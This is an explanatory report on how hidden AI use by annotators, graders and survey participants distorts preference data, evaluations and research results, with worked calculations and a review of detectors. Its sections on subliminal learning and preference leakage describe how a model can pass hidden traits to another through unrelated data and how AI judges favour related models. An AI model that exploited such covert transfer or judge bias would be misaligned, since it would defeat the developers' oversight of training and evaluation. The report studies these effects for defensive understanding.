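Readers caught the invented books Deloitte cited by looking them up. Outside readers don't check contractors' ratings and example answers this way, so the effects of hidden AI use may appear only in the finished model. Ratings and example answers need separate treatment because a chatbot learns what people prefer from the ratings and learns to imitate the answers.

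### How AI labels change a preference

Suppose annotators compare two replies, A and B, and an AI secretly supplies a share *e* of the labels. The share of labels that favour A is then

observed share = (1 − *e*) × *p*(human) + *e* × *p*(AI)

where *p*(human) is the share of people who prefer A and *p*(AI) is how often the AI picks it. If 45% of people prefer A, the AI picks A 90% of the time, and *e* is 30%, the data show 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 90%, or 58.5% for A. Most people prefer B, but the developer sees a clear majority for A.

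A reward model turns these shares into scores. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring A depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores:

score of A − score of B = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The gap is −0.20 when calculated from the 45% of people who prefer A, but +0.34 when calculated from the observed 58.5%. The change of sign matters most because the chatbot would then learn to give the reply that most people like less.

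| Share of labels from the AI | Observed share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| 1% | 45.5% | −0.18 |
| 5% | 47.3% | −0.11 |
| 16% | 52.2% | +0.09 |
| 30% | 58.5% | +0.34 |

The majority label changes once the AI supplies about 11% of the labels. The 1% row matches the rate of ChatGPT use in the Prolific records, and the 16% row matches the rate in the summarising experiment with both a ban and a technical obstacle. The rate of AI use among contractors who score chatbot replies is unknown.

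The example is a bad case because people are almost evenly split and the AI disagrees with them strongly. The error is *e* × (*p*(AI) − *p*(human)), which is zero if the AI picks A as often as people do. If 80% of people preferred A and the AI picked it 90% of the time, a 30% share of AI labels would move the result only from 80% to 83%.

Random clicking only weakens a result, as in the earlier survey example. If those 30% of labels were random clicks, the data would show 46.5% for A and a gap of −0.14, so B would still win.

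### Why more labels do not help

Developers usually deal with noisy labels by collecting more of them. With 100 labels in the example above, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and B still has about a 3% chance of winning. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point and B has practically no chance. But the new annotators use AI as often as the old ones did, so the extra labels only give a more precise estimate of 58.5%, and the developer becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

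The developer also can't tell from the labels how many came from an AI. A result of 58.5% could mean that nobody used AI and 58.5% of people prefer A. It could equally mean that the AI supplied 10% of the labels and 55% of people prefer A, or that it supplied 30% and 45% do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a more general result by Qin and colleagues. If annotators belong to hidden groups with different preferences, the developer can't learn what those groups prefer from comparisons between two replies. That requires rankings of at least three replies, and even these would not show which group was a chatbot.

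According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the standard way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true scores when the data follow that model. With more than two replies, a mixture of human and AI labels generally won't follow it, even if each group's labels do separately. The reward model's scores are then a compromise that may describe neither group.

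The usual quality checks offer little protection. One that Coyne discusses measures how often annotators agree with each other. In the example, two randomly chosen human labels agree 50.5% of the time, and two labels from the contaminated set agree 51.4%, so the AI labels make the data look slightly more reliable. The other compares labels with the designers' answers, which helps only if those answers are the standard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels usually have no true answer, since people may legitimately disagree. It adds that the quality of the finished model is a delayed and noisy sign of any one annotator's effort.

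### Training on AI feedback deliberately

Many developers use AI labels on purpose, which suggests the labels aren't bad in themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave AI models nearly the same labelling guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that starts with AI labels and has people label only 6% or 7% of the data, chosen where human judgement should help most. In tests on two datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, models trained this way did better than models trained entirely on human labels. They also did better than models trained with the same number of human labels spread at random.

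Training on AI labels alone gave mixed results. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the starting model in 59.2% of comparisons on the summaries, but in 49.2% on the conversations, which is no measurable improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the outputs, and AI judges can favour related models, so the comparison with human labels is less reliable than it looks.

Still, the result is strong evidence that a developer can replace most human labels without ruining the chatbot. The method depends on knowing which labels came from the AI, so that the developer can direct human effort where it is needed. When a vendor's contractors secretly use AI, their labels are closer to the random arrangement. The developer pays for human judgement on every label but doesn't know which labels involved any.

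### Model collapse and the reply to it

Contractors also write example answers, and when they have an AI write some of them, a chatbot trained on those answers will imitate that AI. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about this kind of training in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied models that each learn from text the previous model wrote, and called the result model collapse. Early on, the models lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

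Chance alone can cause the early stage of model collapse. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds some view, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 answers. The probability that none of them expresses the view is (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those answers can't learn the view, and neither can a model trained only on that model's output. Shumailov and colleagues add that real models also make errors, which can build up over generations.

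The researchers tested this with a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

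In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't throw away their old data every time they train a model. They trained series of small language models, with up to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on simple stories. The error rose from one model to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but it stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones.

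They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each round of AI data replaces the last, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total and contribute about 1/*i*² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays limited however many rounds there are.

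GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so the protection came from keeping the original data, regardless of whether a human wrote it. The protection was incomplete in one of the other experiments, where image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

### Where the question stands in 2026

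Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use the term for different things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one definition, a model has collapsed if AI data make it any worse, while another requires its error to grow without limit over the generations. The same experiment can therefore count as collapse under the first definition but not the second.

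This explains some apparently contradictory results. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises a proof that keeping any fixed fraction of real data in each generation limits how far the models drift from the original. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed fractions are not enough, and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. Both can be right, since a limited error may still be large. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a stricter theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% AI data can stop a model from improving as its developer collects more data, though the model can still be useful.

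Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat. Their conclusion seems the best reading of the evidence. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) sounds more pessimistic and calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on AI data, but few developers would train a model that way.

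AI text can be very useful in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from outlines did less well. They helped when they made up a third of the mixture and there was enough data, but did harm when they made up two-thirds.

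Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* gains when AI-rewritten text made up anywhere from 10% to 90% of the data. Results were best at 60% to 80%, with an average test score of 16.8, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web text. Leaving out the ordinary text always lowered the score. For web pages rewritten as tutorials, the score fell from 14.3 to 12.3, below the score for web text alone.

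Both teams tested a single round of training, so neither can rule out slow damage over many generations. Their successes came mainly from having a model rewrite existing web pages, so each text had its own human source. Contractors who paste the same task instructions into the same chatbot are instead sampling many times from a model with a fixed prompt, which Niklaus and colleagues say they avoided.

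The resulting sameness can make training data less useful. Niklaus and colleagues had several models turn web pages into maths problems. Of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". In a smaller sample, all of Qwen 3's texts contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of those from another model, SmolLM2, had complete solutions. SmolLM2's texts still made better training data, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to the texts' greater variety. The AI-written summaries of medical abstracts described earlier were also much more alike than the human ones.

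The AI text that contractors submit as their own is a tiny part of all the AI text that developers collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. Contractors' hidden AI use matters more in the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and developers pay for human answers because they want something the web doesn't provide.

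*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) covers one of these later stages, in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. It proposes tracking the model's individual skills and generating new examples for the weak ones. Tracking could show a developer that a skill is getting worse, but not that the supposedly human examples for it came from a chatbot.

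The main remedy for model collapse is to keep enough human data in the training set, which is harder when AI use is hidden. Suppose a developer wants human writing to make up 20% of a dataset and buys that portion from a vendor. If the vendor's contractors had a chatbot write a third of it, the human share is about 13%, but the developer still believes it is 20%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

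A developer might hope to remove the harmful parts of AI data by reading it or filtering it. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this can fail. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and their experiment had four steps:

1. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher continued lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers.
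4. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.

The student then often named cats as its favourite animal, although it had seen only numbers. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically for a student that starts with the same internal settings as its teacher. Under certain conditions, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's settings toward the teacher's, including those behind unrelated traits. The researchers found no transfer between models that started with different settings.

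Later work has weakened that restriction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, the student's preference was stronger than every control's in 97% of runs, with a typical increase in those runs of 35 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, this happened in 14% of runs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger when a student learns from the teacher's written output.

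Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. In one family of models, the random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so the biased teacher must have been using some numbers slightly more often. In another family they kept only 5% to 36%, so order or context presumably carried more of the signal.

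Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect comes from a fine-tuning method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a model's original settings unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called its rank. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. One student that had learned a preference for wolves named them up to 50% of the time under the prompt used in training, but no more than 20% under a different one. The untrained model named them about 9% of the time.

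The claim about LoRA has not held up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, noticed that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues adjusted the rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. With about 26,000 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning passed on the trait strongly too. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues were right, however, that the effect is sensitive to how the developer trains the model.

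Preference labels can also carry a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues scored existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies by how much more a model favoured the preferred reply when told to love owls. Training on high-scoring pairs could make a student model favour owls. A contractor's chatbot doesn't select replies so systematically, and none of these studies tested work in which annotators had secretly used AI. The traits were also mostly simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, but there too the strength of the effect varied a lot between models and preferences.

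The most worrying case of hidden AI use is a contractor who has ChatGPT write example answers for OpenAI's next model, because the two may share a base model. Quirks in ChatGPT's behaviour could then pass to its successor even if reviewers had checked every answer. A contractor who pastes ChatGPT's answers into a Google project probably poses less of this risk. In both cases, ordinary imitation probably has a bigger effect, since a chatbot's style and opinions are visible in its answers.

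### What a record of origin would change

Some of this harm comes from the AI data itself and would remain even if the developer knew about the data. In *RLTHF*, AI labels alone brought no improvement on the chatbot conversations, and too many AI-written textbooks made a model worse. Other AI data helps, or does no harm because the AI agrees with people. A developer who knows which data came from AI can test it and keep what is useful.

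In the preference example, a record of who produced each label would solve the problem with little loss of precision. If the developer had 10,000 labels and discarded the 30% that came from an AI, the remaining 7,000 human labels would give the right answer, 45% for A, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Without the record, the developer would keep all 10,000 labels, and the estimate would be off by 13.5 points.

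Knowing only the overall rate of AI use would help somewhat. The mixture formula can be turned around:

*p*(human) = (observed share − *e* × *p*(AI)) ÷ (1 − *e*)

With the figures above, this is (58.5 − 27) ÷ 0.7, or 45%. The developer could measure *p*(AI) by asking popular chatbots the same questions, and estimate *e* from the kind of random audit described earlier. But contractors probably use AI more on long or tedious comparisons, so an average rate would correct some labels too much and others too little.

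To choose a good mixture of written data, a developer needs to know what share of it is AI text. Someone who follows Kang and colleagues and mixes one-third AI text with ordinary web pages may end up with more than a third, because about a quarter of the web pages already contain some. The share would be nearly half if those pages were entirely AI-written, but many are only partly so, and the developer can't easily find out the true share. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of model collapse show how it happens but don't offer a procedure for judging an unlabelled collection of text.

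A record that named the model would also help with subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI-written data consider how a developer will train on it, because the same data can have a strong effect under one training method and almost none under another. Auditors would also want to know whether the model that wrote the data shares a base with the model being trained. The contractor could tell them this, but they probably couldn't determine it from the text.

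## What hidden AI use does to evaluation and review

A developer that has unknowingly trained a model on AI-written data may rely on human graders to notice the damage. These graders also work through vendors, often for the same pay and under the same time pressure as the people who wrote the data. If they consult a chatbot too, they may overlook the faults that the developer hired them to find.

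### Two graders and one chatbot

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers contain an error. Two people grade every answer, and each misses 20% of the errors. If they work independently, the chance that both miss the same error is 20% × 20%, or 4%, so about four wrong answers get past them. Now suppose both paste the answers into the same chatbot, which also misses 20% of errors, and copy its verdicts. They miss the same 20 errors, so the developer has paid for a second grader who catches nothing the first one missed.

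The copying graders also look more reliable. The independent graders give the same verdict on 68 of the 100 wrong answers (both catch the error in 64 and both miss it in 4), while the copying graders agree on all 100. A vendor that has no answer key and rates its graders by how often they agree would prefer the copying pair, which lets through five times as many errors.

Adding graders doesn't help if they all copy. Five independent graders who decide by majority vote would let through about 6% of the errors, while five who all copy would still let through 20%.

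Occasional copying does less harm. If each of the two graders uses the chatbot on a random half of the answers, both use it on only a quarter of them, and 8 errors get through. If they both use it on the same half, 12 errors get through. The second case is probably closer to what happens, since both graders tend to find the same answers long and tedious.

A better chatbot that misses only 3% of errors would let through three wrong answers, fewer than the two honest graders do. The developer could then ask the chatbot directly and save the graders' wages. But the 3% figure would not hold if the chatbot were the model under test or a closely related one. A model that gave a wrong answer because of a false claim in its training data will probably approve that answer when a grader pastes it in.

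### Labels suggested by an AI

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much an AI's suggestions change people's labels. They preregistered their hypotheses and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people on Prolific. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotes from conversations in New York City about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

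One group of annotators worked without help. The other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, either listed as "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the page. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

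The annotators' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's. The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when working without help, and 81% to 87% with help, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. The number of quotes labelled as showing a vaccine decision based on data rose from 4 to 19. A health department that used the assisted labels would have got a different picture of why people chose to be vaccinated.

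Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade the models. They calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without help, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. In a repeat with the model Llama 3.1, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest rise on a single label was from 0.20 to 0.76. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the human labels differed.

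The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, since the task was subjective and GPT-4 may have pointed out things that people had missed. But a researcher can't use the 0.79 to tell whether they were, because it partly measures how consistent GPT-4 is.

The researchers knew the AI's role because they had supplied the suggestions, and they had an unaided group for comparison. A buyer whose annotators secretly use a chatbot would see only the 0.79. Only one of the three assisted groups knew that the suggestions came from an AI, and its members found them about as helpful as the others did, so the influence doesn't seem to depend on whether annotators know the source. Workers who open a chatbot to save effort would probably copy more than these annotators, who had not asked for suggestions.

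Hidden use would have a smaller effect if annotators used a different model from the one the developer is testing, as they may. This would help only partly, because models tend to agree with each other. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against labels from unaided people. If every annotator had copied GPT-4, a developer testing Llama would still have got an inflated result.

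The other is that only some annotators would use AI. With five annotators per item, majority voting protects well when AI use is rare. If 1% of annotators copy a chatbot, they will almost never be the majority on an item. If a sixth do, as in the summarising experiment when AI use was banned and made harder, they will be the majority on 3.5% of items. If a third do, that rises to 21%. When the honest annotators disagree, as they often do in subjective tasks, fewer than three copied answers can decide the result.

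### Judges that favour related models

Developers often use an AI model as the judge instead, because people are slow and expensive. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe a bias that can arise in three steps:

1. One model, the teacher, writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. A developer trains a second model, the student, on those answers.
3. The teacher, or a model related to it, judges the student's work.

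Preference leakage means that a judge model scores a student model trained on the judge's own answers higher than an equally good but unrelated judge would. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the original three models compare these students in pairs.

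The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers:

leakage = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

The researchers averaged this over the two students in each pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with students based on Mistral 7B, the result was 23.6%, which is the score we would get if each teacher gave 61.8% of the wins to its own student and 38.2% to the other. Three other comparisons gave scores between 16% and 28%. But the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero with both kinds of student, so the bias is common but not universal.

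The judges could not reliably identify answers from their own students. A small classifier trained to do this identified the student 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned recognisable patterns. Some of the bias came from these patterns. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a more neutral style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

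Hidden AI use could create the same link without the developer's knowledge. Suppose contractors use ChatGPT to write example answers, and a vendor sells the answers as human work. A developer trains a model on them, then uses one of OpenAI's models as the judge because it seems independent. The judge favours the new model, and the developer concludes that the training worked.

The size of the bias would depend on what the contractors did:

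| Link between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's example answers | 23.6% |
| A different model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge supplied preference labels instead of answers | 5.2% |

On this evidence, answers secretly written by AI are a bigger problem than preferences secretly chosen by AI, at least for this bias. Leakage also increased with the share of AI answers in the training data. The researchers tried shares from 10% upwards and found no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. They did not test secret use, and contractors who edit a chatbot's answers would remove some of the style that the judge responds to.

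A developer worried about preference leakage could hire people to judge the model, but if those people ask ChatGPT which answer is better, the bias returns. Correcting the AI judge's scores has a similar weakness. The best method Li and colleagues tried reduced a measure of the judge's favouritism from 17.8 to 7.3, but they needed human judgements to identify the judge's mistakes.

### Distorted research results

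Academic researchers face a related problem when the people they study use AI. Asher, Gold and colleagues found suspected AI use among about 9% of their Prolific participants and simulated how such use affects an experiment. They report in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* that it can shrink the measured effect by 10%. Sehgal and colleagues give the figures as a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of participants use AI. We would expect this fall if the treatment had no effect on the AI users' answers (0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36).

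Detecting an effect of 0.36 instead of 0.40 takes about 23% more participants, because the required sample grows with the square of the ratio between the effect sizes, and (0.40 ÷ 0.36)² is 1.23. Asher and colleagues put the increase at up to 30%. The rest may come from extra variation, because the suspected AI users scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than other participants. The suspected AI users also answered questionnaires less consistently, so their high scores don't show that they were paying attention.

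In the audit that Rothschild and his co-authors criticised, Westwood and Frederick projected a distortion in the opposite direction. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick estimated that a 4.4% rate of AI help would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. To have that effect, the AI-assisted answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points (2.3 ÷ 0.044). That is possible if nearly all of them take the same side on a question that divides people evenly, but it is close to a worst case.

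Rothschild and colleagues add that the audit came without the survey questions, the sampling procedure or the method of analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4.4% figure is right. The table shows how both estimates change with the rate of AI use, if nothing else changes.

| Share of answers with AI help | Measured effect (true effect 0.40) | Inflation of a result (52-point difference) |
|---|---|---|
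| 1% | 0.396 | 0.5 points |
| 4.4% | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 0.36 | 5.2 points |
| 33% | 0.27 | 17 points |

The overall rate of ChatGPT use in the Prolific records was 1%. At that rate, either error would be too small to matter in most studies, though an error of half a percentage point could still change who leads in a very close poll. At a rate of one third, as in the summarising experiments, either error would ruin almost any result.

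When some groups use AI more than others to answer a survey, the results can show differences of opinion that don't exist. Janet Xu, who surveyed Prolific users about AI help with writing, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that differences in AI use between groups could bias opinion data. Suppose half of new members and half of long-standing members support a policy, and a chatbot supports it 90% of the time. If 20% of new members and 5% of long-standing members let the chatbot answer, the survey will show 58% support among new members and 52% among long-standing ones. The researcher may then look for reasons why new members support the policy more.

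Reanalyses of real surveys suggest that AI-generated responses affect findings from written answers more than multiple-choice results. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) removed responses that looked AI-written from four of their own surveys, whose participants were recruited mainly through Prolific. Multiple-choice percentages mostly stayed about the same, with moderate changes in some participant groups. The themes they drew from written answers changed more, including how prominent each theme was and what evidence supported it.

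The researchers had no record of who had used AI, and identified suspicious responses partly by their similarity to one another. Removing similar answers is bound to make some themes less prominent, even if people wrote every answer. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a participant may paste in a chatbot's story about their experience and then answer the multiple-choice questions honestly. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that the systematic distortion arises when AI shapes how someone arrives at an answer, not just how they word it.

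### Contaminated human baselines

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues warned that workers' use of AI would make crowdsourced data less useful as a "human gold standard" for judging AI output. The direction of the error depends on whether the chatbot is better or worse at the task than the workers. Suppose people working alone would score 60% on a test, and a chatbot scores 90%. If a third of the people copy its answers, the human baseline rises to 70%. The developer of a new model that scores 65% would then report that it does worse than people, although it does better than people working alone.

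The opposite can happen on tests made up of questions that current models get wrong. If the chatbot scores only 20%, the same amount of copying lowers the baseline from 60% to 47%. A model that scores 50% would then appear to beat people who would have outscored it without AI.

Researchers use some tests, which have no right answers, to find out whether a model's judgements resemble people's. If those people secretly use AI, the models look more human than they are, for the same reason that GPT-4's F1 score rose when annotators saw its suggestions.

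Concern about human baselines has already influenced how researchers design tests. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. The researchers gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, added irrelevant material, and found that the features each model named stayed similar in meaning. They avoided a new comparison with people, partly because of the cost and partly because they consider crowdsourced baselines increasingly contaminated.

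This method needs no new human answers, but it measures consistency, so a model that overlooks the same victim every time would score well. Kilov and colleagues address this with earlier studies comparing models with people, which they use to show that models do well on simple cases. Their test therefore still depends on those human baselines being sound.

They also overstate the contamination. They cite estimates that 30% to 90% of responses may be compromised, but that range covers fraud of all kinds. They describe 45% of the submissions in one study as AI-mediated, but that figure comes from Rilla and colleagues, who counted participants who tried to copy or paste something. The more direct evidence points to much lower rates in ordinary surveys on Prolific.

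A researcher who can't trust an online baseline can collect one in person. Zhang and colleagues did this for their study of survey platforms, in which research assistants supervised 211 people. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests meant to expose AI agents, so a researcher who had used those tests online without a baseline would have mistaken many real people for machines. But supervising people in person costs more and limits who can take part, which is why researchers moved online.

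### Control groups that use AI

Experiments on the effects of AI usually compare people who may use it with a control group who may not. If some of the control group use it anyway, the two groups become more alike. When hidden users benefit as much as open ones and everyone in the AI group uses it,

measured effect = (1 − share of controls using AI) × true effect

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, avoided this problem by holding supervised sessions in person. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI, then took tests without help. Access to AI raised their immediate test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain persisted a week later. If the experiment had taken place online and a third of the control group had secretly used AI, the measured gain would have been only 0.18.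 Hidden AI use in the control group would also make a trial of whether AI helps novices do something dangerous underestimate the danger.

Telling an online control group not to use AI is unlikely to be enough, since a request alone made little difference in the summarising experiment. Those workers had no strong reason to care about the study. Students or professionals might follow the rule more closely, or might find it harder to stop because they depend heavily on AI in their daily work.

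*Innovation Economics #1*, a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment with stricter checks. The experimenters asked members of the control group whether they had used ChatGPT, required them to take a screenshot every minute, and excluded anyone they caught. The group with access to ChatGPT finished its task 37% faster, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. Screenshots would not reveal a chatbot on a second device, such as a phone, so some hidden use could have remained. In that case, the true benefit was probably larger than measured.

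Excluding the rule-breakers creates a new problem. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the people who break the rule may be less skilled, more hurried or more familiar with AI than the rest. Once the researchers remove them from the control group, similar people remain in the AI group, and the comparison is no longer fair. Keeping everyone and correcting the result afterwards avoids this:

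true effect = measured effect ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

With the figures above, 0.18 ÷ (1 − 1/3) gives 0.27 again. But the researchers need to know how many controls used AI, and hidden users often won't admit it, as the summarising experiment showed.

Hidden AI use makes findings of no difference especially hard to interpret. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well teams assessed whether quantitative social science research could be reproduced, and found that AI help gave teams no advantage over people working without it. Secret AI use in the human-only teams would push the result toward no difference. That possibility is not evidence that it happened in this study, but anyone who wants to conclude that AI helps little with such work needs to know how the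 researchers kept it out of the human-only teams.

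## Detecting AI use from text and behaviour

Researchers who want to keep AI out of a control group, and vendors that want to remove it from a project, first have to detect it. Some Prolific workers handed over their chat histories, but few workers will, so researchers and vendors look for signs of AI in the finished text or in how the worker produced it. Any such test will miss some AI work and wrongly flag some human work. Its sensitivity is the share of AI work it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of human work it flags.

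### How text classifiers work

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The simplest detectors run a text through a model and measure how predictable its words were, usually as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually followed. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so AI text usually has low perplexity. But text by a person who uses common words in common patterns also has low perplexity, and these detectors can't distinguish it from AI text.

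Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that are hard to classify, generate AI texts that closely match them, and train their classifier further on both. A trained classifier can detect many signs besides predictability, but it can't provide an explanation of its result that an accused worker could check.

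A buyer can also train a classifier for one task, as Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West did for summaries of medical abstracts. The classifier learns what a chatbot's answer to that task looks like, so it can succeed where a general detector fails. But the buyer needs answers known to be written by humans, and most new tasks have none from before ChatGPT. The classifier may also become less accurate when workers switch to a newer chatbot.

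### Accuracy on longer texts

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 published writers and predated ChatGPT. Three recent models wrote the AI passages. They wrote half from a basic prompt and the other half after reading five passages by one of the writers and trying to imitate the style.

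| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Basic AI text missed | Style-imitating AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

In scientific writing, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. The true false-positive rate could also be as high as about 0.6%, even though there were no false positives in 495 human passages. Still, these results are far better than in 2023, when GPTZero missed four out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

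Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, got similar results for the same three companies' detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and matching AI text. They chose each detector's threshold (the score above which it flags a text) using the same passages they tested it on, so a buyer should expect somewhat worse results. Even with this advantage, RoBERTa, an older open detector, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the type of text.

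Many research detectors do much worse in later tests than in the papers that introduced them. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) notes that the inventors of the detector Fast-DetectGPT reported an AUROC of 0.99, while three later tests by other researchers gave 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46.

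Creo and Ranganath ran 16 detectors on the same 5,000 texts and got AUROC scores from 0.52 to 0.93, with their own detector at the top. The runner-up, MAGE, scored 0.91, but with its threshold set to flag only 1% of human texts, it caught just 4% of the AI texts. A buyer who plans to accuse people of using AI should ask for the detection rate at a low false positive rate instead of the AUROC.

Even leading detectors disagree. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classified as AI-generated and half as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram classified as AI-generated and GPTZero as human. The comparison can't show whether GPTZero missed AI-generated articles or Pangram wrongly flagged human ones, but Pangram's very low false-positive rate on older articles makes the first more likely.

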